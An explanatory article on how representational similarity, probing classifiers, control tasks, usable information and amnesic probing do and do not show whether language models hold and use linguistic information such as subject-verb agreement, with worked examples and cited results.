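# Representational similarity versus similarity in how representations are used

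## What is the difference between holding the same information and using it the same way?

Representational similarity is how similarly two neural networks arrange the same inputs in their internal states. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience measure it to find out whether networks with different architectures, training data or training goals have learned similar things. It does not measure what each network computes from those states, and two networks can hold the same information, in much the same arrangement, and use it differently. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the available measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn that seemingly similar representations can yield different outputs and that similar outputs can come from different representations.

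### Representations, readouts and training objectives

A neural network with $L$ layers is a chain of functions, $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The representation of an input at layer $l$ is the vector of activations that the first $l$ layers produce. The remaining layers, which turn this vector into an output, are the readout at that layer. A claim about how a network uses a representation is therefore a claim about the readout.

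A training objective is the quantity that training pushes a network to improve. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and three objectives are common:

- Next-token prediction rewards a model for giving high probability to each token on the basis of the tokens before it. Such a model is autoregressive.
- Masked-token prediction hides some of the tokens in a text and rewards the model for restoring them from the visible text on both sides.
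- Masked-diffusion prediction also hides tokens, but the hidden share varies from almost nothing to the whole text. The finished model can then write by starting from a fully hidden text and filling it in over several passes.

The training objective affects which words a model can use to make a prediction. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", an autoregressive model must predict "are" from the five words before it. A model trained with either masked objective can also use "on the table".

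### One sentence, two models

English present-tense verbs agree with their subject in number, so agreement is a convenient test of what a model does with information it holds. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, built a large test from Wikipedia sentences. They illustrated the problem with "the keys to the cabinet", which needs a plural verb because the subject is "keys", although the singular "cabinet" is closer to the verb. An intervening noun of the opposite number is called an attractor, and people sometimes mistakenly make the verb agree with it.

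Two language models that have processed "The keys to the cabinet" could both encode in their internal states that the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular, yet use this information differently. One might choose a verb that agrees with the subject ("are"), while the other's readout ignores the subject's number and matches the verb to the nearest noun ("is").

| Sentence opening | Subject model | Nearest-noun model |
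|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are |

The difference appears only in the two openings where one noun is singular and the other is plural. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) uses the same four-way split of test sentences for this reason.

An average over ordinary text can hide a large difference in how two networks use information, because few sentences reveal it. Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM (a type of network that processes a sentence one word at a time) to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural, and compared it with a network that received only the sentence's common nouns, in order. Over the whole test set, the full network was wrong 0.83% of the time and the noun-only network 4.2%. When the last noun before the verb was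 an attractor, meaning that its number differed from the subject's, the full network's error rate was 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, while the noun-only network's was 46.4%. Copying the number of the most recent noun would have given the wrong answer on every one of these sentences.

In the same study, an LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder agreement cases, an early hint that the training objective also matters. However, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) cautions that such early LSTM findings do not carry over directly to modern architectures.

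### Four claims about a pair of models

When someone reports that two models "have learned the same thing", the report may amount to any of four claims. Applied to the subject's number, they are:

- Shared decodable information: a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's representations, can predict the subject's number from either model. (Control tasks, in which the labels are random, help to show whether the probe has merely memorised its answers.)
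- Representational similarity: the two models arrange the test sentences in a similar geometry, so that sentences which lie close together in one also lie close together in the other.
- Similarity of use: the subject's number plays the same causal role in both models. If an experimenter changed it inside either one, the choice of verb would change in the same way.
- Behavioural similarity: the two models give the same outputs on a stated set of inputs.

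The same information can be decoded from the subject model and the nearest-noun model, and the geometry of their representations can be arbitrarily similar. But they use that information differently, and whether they count as behaviourally similar depends on which rows of the table the tester happened to include.

Two models can both depend on the same information without using it in the same way. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first distinguish information that an observer can decode from information that enters the computation. They then distinguish causal relevance, meaning that changing a component alters behaviour, from causal role, meaning the operation that the component performs. Suppose an experimenter erased every trace of grammatical number from both of the imagined models. Both would start to make agreement errors,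 so number is causally relevant in both, but the experiment would not reveal that one model had relied on "keys" and the other on "cabinet".

### What a similarity score measures

The most widely used score for representational similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2019. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $n$ inputs, each row holding the first model's representation of that input, and let $Y$ be the corresponding matrix for the second model. The two matrices may have different numbers of columns. Subtract from each column its mean to obtain $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$. Linear CKA, as *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) gives it, is then

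$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert \tilde{X}^{\top}\tilde{Y} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \tilde{X}^{\top}\tilde{X} \rVert_F \; \lVert \tilde{Y}^{\top}\tilde{Y} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each model defines a table of similarities between every pair of inputs, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation, or multiplying all of it by one constant, leaves the score unchanged. Stretching it in one direction only does change the score, a property that *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) contrasts with older measures that ignore every invertible linear map.

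Suppose the inputs in the agreement example are the four openings in the table, and both models represent each opening with two coordinates. One coordinate is the subject's number and the other is the nearest noun's, with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The two models then have identical representations and a CKA of exactly 1, but they use those representations differently. Their readouts disagree because one takes the subject coordinate and the other takes the nearest-noun coordinate.

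Now suppose we multiply the nearest-noun coordinate by three in one model only. A linear probe can still read both numbers without error from both models, but CKA falls to 0.78, so shared decodable information does not guarantee similar geometry. A high CKA score does not guarantee shared information either. If we triple the nearest-noun coordinate in both models and delete the subject coordinate from one of them, CKA is 0.99, even though that model no longer holds the subject's number. This happens because CKA gives more weight to directions along which the representations vary a lot, so a grammatical feature that accounts for little of the variation has little effect on the score. Linear decodability in one model is guaranteed to carry over to the other only when the score is exactly 1, which means the two representations match up to rotation and overall scale on the inputs tested.

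Nearest-neighbour overlap is an alternative measure. For each input, it finds the $k$ other inputs closest to it in each model, then averages the share of these neighbours that the two models have in common.

### Which claims follow from which

Similar use implies shared information. If the subject's number has the same causal role in two models, each must encode it in a form its own readout can use. A probe at least as flexible as that readout could find it, though a linear probe might miss it. Similar use does not imply similar geometry, because the models may encode the number differently and have readouts to match. It does not imply equal outputs either, since two models that both take the verb's number from the subject can still predict different verbs, one "are" and the other "were".

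Equal outputs are weak evidence that two systems use information the same way unless the test inputs distinguish between the candidate rules, as the table shows. Even a perfect match on every input would not determine the internal states. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove in *Not all solutions are created equal* that, for a simple class of networks, the same input-output map is compatible with many different hidden representations.

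Unequal outputs are more informative than equal ones. When two models disagree on an input, their representations at a given layer or their readouts must differ, so if the representations are identical, the readouts differ. Klabunde and colleagues state a related rule for whole networks: different outputs imply dissimilar representations at some layer, unless the final classification layer alone accounts for the difference. This doesn't guarantee that the representations differ at the particular layer a researcher compares.

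### Three meanings of "functional similarity"

Researchers often contrast representational similarity with "functional similarity", but the second term has no settled meaning. Klabunde and colleagues use it to mean a comparison of outputs. Braun and colleagues similarly use "function" to mean the map from inputs to outputs, and they conclude that either kind of similarity can occur without the other.

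Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, reach what looks like the opposite result, namely that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. The conflict disappears once their definitions are on the table. They call two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ functionally similar for a task $Y$ when

$$I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = I(Z_1; Y \mid Z_2) = 0$$

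This condition means that anyone who has one of the representations learns nothing more about the correct answer from the other. In this part of Almudévar and Ortega's theory, representational similarity is the same condition applied to the whole input instead of the answer, so it depends on what the representations contain, not on their geometry. It implies the first condition, because two representations that contain the same information about the input must contain the same information about anything computed from it. The implication concerns an ideal readout, and Almudévar and Ortega note that the two models' actual readouts may still make different predictions. They also give a practical version based on usable information, which counts only what a stated family of readouts, such as all linear classifiers, can extract.

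A third sense of functional similarity is equal causal role, which Hu and colleagues' distinctions bring out. In the keys and cabinet example, the subject model and the nearest-noun model are functionally similar if the term means equal information for the best possible readout, because both hold the subject's number, which determines the correct verb. They are functionally dissimilar if the term means equal outputs on all four openings or equal causal role. From here on, "behavioural similarity" means equal outputs, "shared usable information" means equal information available to a stated family of readouts, and "similarity of use" means equal causal role.

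### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the current interest in comparing representations comes from a conjecture by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks with different training objectives, data and even kinds of input, such as images and text, are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". They argue that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so broad training should push capable models towards the same solution. They report that, among 78 vision models, those that performed well across tasks had representations more similar to one another than those that performed poorly. They also found that better language models aligned more closely with vision models on pictures and their captions. However, nearest-neighbour overlap between the language and vision models reached only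 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong alignment. The rise in alignment as language models improved also depended on the measure. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that the original study had found only "a very weak trend" with CKA.

Two 2026 studies narrow the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wide representations get high CKA scores by chance when the number of inputs is limited, and that searching for the best-matching pair of layers favours deep models. The study estimated the chance level by shuffling which caption went with which image, and counted only the similarity above it. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between language-model capability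 and linear CKA, a global measure, from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation with nearest-neighbour overlap, a local measure, stayed near 0.85. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the split between local and global is slightly misplaced. It compared the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs in each model, a global structure, and found that agreement on which inputs are linked also grows with capability. Agreement on the distances was much weaker, both locally and globally. Both studies mainly pair vision models with language models, so they do not directly compare two text objectives, and none of their scores involves a readout.

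## What does a successful probe show about a model?

A similarity score cannot show whether a network represents a particular property, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, so researchers usually train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the network's representation. A successful probe shows that a classifier of that kind can make the prediction. It does not show whether the network had already computed the property or the probe did much of the computation, nor whether the network uses the property.

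### How researchers train a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the probing method. A researcher runs labelled text through a trained network without changing its weights, and records the representation $f_l(x)$ of each word or sentence $x$ at a chosen layer $l$. She then trains a separate classifier $g$ to predict the label $z$ from $f_l(x)$, and measures its accuracy on held-out examples. The classifier may be linear, scoring each label by a weighted sum of the activations, or it may be a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network whose hidden layers can combine activations in more complicated ways.

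Suppose a probe uses a network's representations to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, and gets 97% of them right. The network may have computed each word's part of speech and represented nouns in one region and verbs in another. Or the representations may only make it easy to tell words apart, and the probe may have learned from its training labels that "cabinet" is a noun. This would also produce a high score, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech.

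Baselines help a little in interpreting a probe's accuracy. Researchers compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, of a probe trained on word vectors that ignore context, or of a probe trained on the same network with random weights. Belinkov reports that probes decode a good deal of information even from random networks. He also finds that earlier papers took high accuracy as evidence of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these words.

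### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For part-of-speech tagging it works as follows:

1. Train a probe on the real task, which is to give each word in a text one of 45 part-of-speech labels.
2. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 labels at random, in proportion to how common the labels are. "Cabinet" might draw "preposition", and it then keeps that label in every sentence.
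3. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same representations to predict the random labels.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and recalling its label.

Suppose there are only two labels, noun and verb, which are equally common, and the test text is 1,000 words long. Of these words, 960 appeared in the probe's training data and 40 are new. Among the familiar words, 40 are ones like "love", which can be either a noun or a verb. A probe that only memorises will label the 920 unambiguous familiar words correctly and guess the other 80, getting half of them right, so it scores 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. On the control task no word is ambiguous, so the same probe gets all 960 familiar words and half of the new ones right, or 98%.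 Its selectivity is therefore 96 − 98 = −2 points. A different probe might read a direction along which the network has separated nouns from verbs, but not distinguish one noun from another. It might also score 96% on the real task, but it would be right only about half the time on the control task, so its selectivity would be about 46 points.

Hewitt and Liang applied the test to ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers that take context into account. These are their results for part-of-speech probes on the lower of the two layers:

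| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes predict the real labels almost equally well. But the large MLP could learn arbitrary labels nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is poor evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal. The most popular way to restrain a probe was dropout, which randomly switches off some activations during training, but it did not reliably help.

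The choice of probe was less clear on a harder task, in which the probes had to identify the word that each other word depends on grammatically. The large MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe was more selective (6.6) but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simpler probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure, and that a researcher might reasonably use an MLP for this task and constrain it in other ways.

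Selectivity can also change the result of a comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found that ELMo's lower layer was better for part of speech, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on that layer, at 97.2% against 96.6% on the upper. But its selectivity was higher on the upper layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest an alternative explanation for the lower layer's higher accuracy, which is that words are easier to identify in a layer closer to the input, and this helps the probe predict parts of speech. These results do not establish which layer represents part of speech better.

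Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. For example, a researcher might probe the last word of "The keys to the cabinet" for the subject's number. Giving "cabinet" a random label would not create a comparable control task, because the real label depends on "keys".

### The information-theoretic reply

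Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the question that control tasks are meant to answer. They start from the common description of probing as a way to find out how much information a representation contains about a property, and they take "information" in its standard technical sense. If $T$ is the property and $R$ the representation, the mutual information between them is

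$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Their argument has two steps. A network computes its representation from the sentence $S$ alone, and computation cannot add information about anything, so $I(T;R)$ cannot exceed $I(T;S)$. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that the network never gives two different sentences the same representation. They consider this a mild assumption, since there are far more possible vectors than sentences. Under it, an ideal observer could work back from the representation to the sentence, and so nothing has been lost either:

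$$I(T;R) = I(T;S)$$

Pimentel and colleagues were writing about BERT, a widely used model trained to restore hidden words, but their proof covers any network that gives different sentences different representations, including an untrained one. Any two such networks hold exactly the same information about the subject's number and every other property of the sentence. Since this is true of almost any pair of models, it doesn't show what either model has learned.

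On this view a probe's score is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Hewitt and Liang ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task, which Pimentel and colleagues call a "false dichotomy". Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. A control task always gives "love" the same label, so the best solution is a look-up table, whereas in real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, and they see no reason to penalise memory, since it is part of knowing a language.

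Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP probe often labelled "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, when the correct label was singular. They suspected that the probe had combined two cues, the final "s" and the word's status as a name, to draw a distinction that ELMo itself did not make. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the MLP made fewer errors overall than the simpler probe, and so misrepresented the network less often.

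Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show why the ideal observer is a poor guide in practice. They compared BERT's representations with fastText, word vectors that ignore context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about the label was 3.61 bits, of which 0.39 remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. But in six of the eleven languages, BERT did no better than fastText or did slightly worse. In theory BERT cannot do worse, since its representation of a word also determines which word it is. They attribute the result to the difficulty of learning from a limited number of examples. How easily a probe can extract information therefore matters even when the total amount is fixed. They conclude that future work should define and measure ease of extraction.

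Pimentel and colleagues replaced control tasks with "control functions", which remove the context from the representation and leave the labels unchanged. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as they are random. The remaining dispute is whether a probe should measure total or accessible information, and only accessible information can distinguish one network from another.

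### Control accuracy depends on the representation too

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found that a probe's accuracy on a control task for GPT-2, an autoregressive language model, depends partly on the network's trained weights. Control accuracy therefore doesn't measure only the probe's capacity to memorise, although Hewitt and Liang had reasoned that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan trained probes on a part-of-speech control task using the trained network and then a copy with randomly reset weights. The reset lowered the MLP probe's control accuracy from 69.6% to 45.7% and the linear probe's from 48.8% to 35.8%.

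A probe that has to memorise a label for each word must first recognise the word, and some representations make that easier than others. Hewitt and Liang's explanation of the two ELMo layers relies on this, so Li and colleagues' result does not overturn it. But the result does mean that selectivity cannot be treated as purely a correction for the power of the probe. Two models may differ in selectivity because words are easier to recognise in one of them, even if the property is equally accessible in both. A comparison between models therefore needs the probe's accuracy on the property and its accuracy on the memorised labels, as well as the difference between them.

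Description length is another measure of ease of extraction. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, and it reflects both the probe's complexity and its errors. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies this measure to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and argues that, unlike selectivity, it does not require researchers to tune the probe's settings.

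### Usable information

Both sides of the argument can agree on a definition that names the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for this family when it can see $X$ is the loss of its best member:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

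Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$ gives to the true answer $y$ after seeing $x$. The usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces the loss, compared with the best prediction that the family can make without it:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues' argument applies. With a smaller family, the argument fails because computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text, but a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it.

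The same thing can happen inside a network. Suppose a layer stores the subject's grammatical number in two coordinates, each of which is +1 or −1. The subject is plural when the signs match and singular when they differ, and all four combinations are equally common. Without the representation, the uncertainty about the number is one bit. The best linear probe can only give each answer a probability of one half, so the linearly usable information is zero. A probe with a hidden layer can recover the number perfectly, so for that probe the usable information is the full bit. If the next layer multiplies the two coordinates and stores the product, the total information about the number stays the same, but a linear probe can now read it without error.

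Whether a probe has "extracted" a property or "learned" it then depends on the family of classifiers, which the formula leaves to the researcher. For studying how the network uses a property, the natural family would be one that resembles the network's own readout, and linear classifiers are only a convenient substitute.

Usable information still includes whatever a probe can infer from the identity of a word. To separate this out, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure how much the representation adds for a reader who already has a baseline $B$, such as a word vector without context:

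$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R, B)$$

By this measure, part of speech and similar properties remain accessible at deeper layers than earlier probing had suggested. This fits the ELMo comparison, in which raw accuracy favoured the layer nearer the input.

### A recent case of false success

Controls still catch errors in current work. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained MLP probes to predict the answers to simple questions from the internal states of six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A probe succeeded on an item if the right answer was among its ten best guesses. When the task was to name an object's usual colour, the probes succeeded on 82% to 88% of items, depending on the model. Control probes, trained on the same internal states but with the answers shuffled among the objects, succeeded on 88%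 to 99%, so the original probes failed the selectivity check in all six models.

These scores are high because there are few colour words, so a probe that ignores the object and lists the most common colours will usually include the right one in ten guesses. Memorised pairs of object and colour cannot explain the scores, because Nadaf tested the probes only on objects absent from their training. The control therefore exposed a different shortcut from the one Hewitt and Liang designed it to detect. On another task, naming a word's first letter, the best probe on one of the models reached 91%, compared with 35% for its control, which is much better evidence that the answer is decodable. The rejected cases do not show that colour is missing from the models, because a test on which guessing scores so highly could hardly have detected it.

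### Properties that the task did not need

Even a selective probe does not show whether the network needs the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network tell the three answers apart. They trained comparison networks on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs and probed both sets of networks for tense. The probe's training and test data had no relevant verbs in common, so the probe could not succeed by memorising words.

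The table gives the probe's accuracy for one of the architectures, an LSTM that averages its states over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Word vectors at the start of training | Ordinary pairs (%) | Past-tense pairs only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on other text | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Random | 63.8 | 63.1 |

The probe did almost as well on the network that did not need tense for its task. The second row shows that most of what the probe found was already in the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell by about 19 points in both networks when Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors instead. The probe still found some tense information in those networks. In a further experiment with artificial strings, the researchers inserted a letter at random into half of the strings. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance.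 Networks with smaller representations retained less of this irrelevant information.

These networks were small and of a kind that language models have since replaced, but the result is still a counterexample. It shows that a probe can reach high accuracy even when the training task gives a network no reason to use the property. The experiment does not show that the networks trained on ordinary pairs ignored tense, and they may well have used it. It also does not show that the other networks would give the same answers for a present-tense sentence. Some evidence, however, links decodability to use. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which models' predictions tended to be consistent with a property when the property was easy to extract, as measured by description length.

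Researchers have found a related mismatch during the training of larger models. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed twelve linguistic properties through 19 stages in the training of two autoregressive models. At each stage they measured a linear probe's selectivity and how sensitive the model's next-token loss was to changes along the directions the probe used. Decodability usually rose and then levelled off. For part of speech, the share of the loss's sensitivity along those directions peaked early and then declined. A property can therefore stay easy to decode while its importance for the model's predictions changes, at least by this measure.

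### Equal probe accuracy in two models

Suppose linear probes recover the grammatical number of a sentence's subject with 95% accuracy from each of two language models, and both probes clearly beat suitable controls and a baseline without context. The subject's number is then linearly decodable from both models, on sentences like those in the test. This is a substantive finding, because a model could encode number in many ways that a linear probe could not decode.

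Probes may detect grammatical number equally well in two models that hold different information about it. One model might fail to represent number when the subject is far from the verb, the other when the plural is irregular, as in "children". Two probes with 95% accuracy could disagree on as many as one sentence in ten. The models may also encode number differently. The researcher trains a separate probe for each model, so both probes can succeed even if they rely on quite different directions. Applying a probe trained on one model to the other is a stricter test of whether they encode number in the same way.

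Equal probe accuracy is not evidence that two networks have learned the same amount. Hewitt and Liang also ran their part-of-speech probes on a network with ELMo's word vectors but untrained layers for processing context. The MLP scored 97.1% on this network and 97.0% on ELMo's upper layer. The linear probe's selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo.

Unequal probe accuracy also needs careful interpretation. Almudévar and Ortega show that two representations may differ for a limited family of probes but be equivalent for a more flexible one.

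No probe can distinguish the subject model from the nearest-noun model when their representations are identical, because probing doesn't involve the readout. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the representation and observe the output. Amnesic probing, for instance, would remove only the subject's number and measure how each model's predictions change.

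## How can one test whether a model uses the information it holds?

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, an experimenter can remove it from the network's internal state or replace it with the corresponding information from another input. Both are harder than they sound, because nobody knows in advance exactly where in the state the information lies.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed from BERT's representations everything that a linear probe could use to predict a property, and then measured how well BERT still predicted words. For part of speech, the procedure is as follows:

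1. Collect BERT's final representations of a large number of words, each with its part-of-speech label.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label. The rows of its weight matrix $W$ are the directions it reads.
3. Multiply every representation $h$ by a projection matrix $P$ chosen so that $WPh = 0$. This flattens the representations along those directions and leaves the rest alone.
4. Train a new classifier on what remains and repeat, until the latest classifier scores within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.
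5. Pass the flattened representations to BERT's word-prediction layer and count how often it still gives the right word.

The method is called iterative nullspace projection because of the repetition in step 4. The repetition is necessary because a network may encode a property more than once, so a second classifier can still predict the property after the first one's directions are removed.

In the example of the keys and the cabinet, each representation has one coordinate for the subject's number and one for the nearest noun's. A probe for the subject's number reads the first coordinate, and the projection sets it to zero. The subject model then lacks the information that determines its verb, while the nearest-noun model produces the same verbs as before.

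A drop in accuracy is not enough to show use, since almost any damage to a representation makes predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues added two controls. One removes the same number of directions, chosen at random, and the property counts as used only if removing its own directions does more harm. The other gives the correct labels back, as extra inputs, and retrains the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage. If it does not, the projection must have removed something else as well. (They call this second control "selectivity", but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure.)

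### How far probing accuracy tracked importance

The table gives Elazar and colleagues' results for six grammatical properties. All values are percentages except the number of directions. BERT's word accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After restoring the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
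| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Probes detected the start and end of phrases about 25 points better than guessing, but removing this information did no harm. Probes were least accurate on grammatical relations, whose removal did the most damage. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was within 0.1 of zero (p = 0.87), and Elazar and colleagues concluded that the two are unrelated.

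Six data points can't support such a strong conclusion, and it also depends on how probe performance is measured. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy in the table, but it beats always guessing the most common label by only 7 points. If we rank the properties by this margin instead, the correlation with damage rises to about 0.8. The result for phrase boundaries is more solid because it shows directly that a property can be easy to decode but unnecessary for the prediction.

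Even this result applies to only one layer and one kind of input. In these experiments BERT could see the word it was predicting, which is why its accuracy was so high. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%, so the information may have helped slightly. Removing part-of-speech information (12 labels) lowered accuracy much more, from 57.0% to 33.3%, with the effect concentrated in grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In one example, BERT predicted "rotate" where it had previously predicted "and".

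### More precise removal

BERT's representations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, which can hold little information of any kind. In the control for grammatical relations, removing random directions was enough to cut word accuracy to 12.3%, and restoring the labels did not bring accuracy back to its original level.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with two gentler methods. Mean projection takes the average representation of the words with a given label, subtracts the average of all the other words, and removes the direction of the difference. It removes only one direction per label, which makes 45 for the finer part-of-speech labels, compared with 765 overlapping directions for iterative projection in the same study. LEACE also removes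 one direction per label, and is proven to remove all linear information about the property. The table shows word accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 labels | Part of speech, 12 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
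| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With iterative projection, removing random directions reduced accuracy more than removing the property's own directions in two of the three cases, so the original finding for the finer part-of-speech labels did not replicate. With the gentler methods, removing the property's own directions reduced accuracy more for all three properties, and restoring the labels raised accuracy above its original level. BERT therefore seems to use these properties, but much less than the first study suggested. The estimated accuracy loss from removing grammatical relations fell from 87 points to 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

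The last two figures differ by a factor of two, although both methods reduce a linear probe's accuracy to near chance. The size of the effect depends on how one removes the property, so it does not measure how much the model relies on that property. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment. They could not obtain the data for phrase boundaries, so nobody has checked that null result with the newer methods.

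### When removal changes nothing

A null result is harder to interpret than a drop in accuracy. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested amnesic probing on a task where they knew which information the answer required. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single noun phrase. "Some dogs bark" implies "Some animals bark", but "No dogs bark" does not imply "No animals bark". The answer depends on only two features: how the two noun phrases are related (here, the second is more general) and whether the surrounding sentence permits replacing a noun phrase with a more general one or a more specific one.

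One of Rozanova and colleagues' models, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on such inferences, answered 79.8% of the items correctly. Linear probes could detect both features in its final representation. The researchers removed each feature separately until the probes performed close to chance, and then removed both together. The model's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point each time. By the usual reasoning, this means the model uses neither feature, even though the two features determine the answer.

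They then ran the same procedure on the task labels to remove information about the answer itself. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, to 78%, so the procedure had evidently left some of that information behind in a form that the linear probes missed. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that it removed too little because each feature has only two or three labels, while the representation has many dimensions. The procedure did not fail on every model, since a second model lost 16.5 points in the same test. They propose instead keeping only the directions that the probes identify, which gave results closer to what one would expect from the task.

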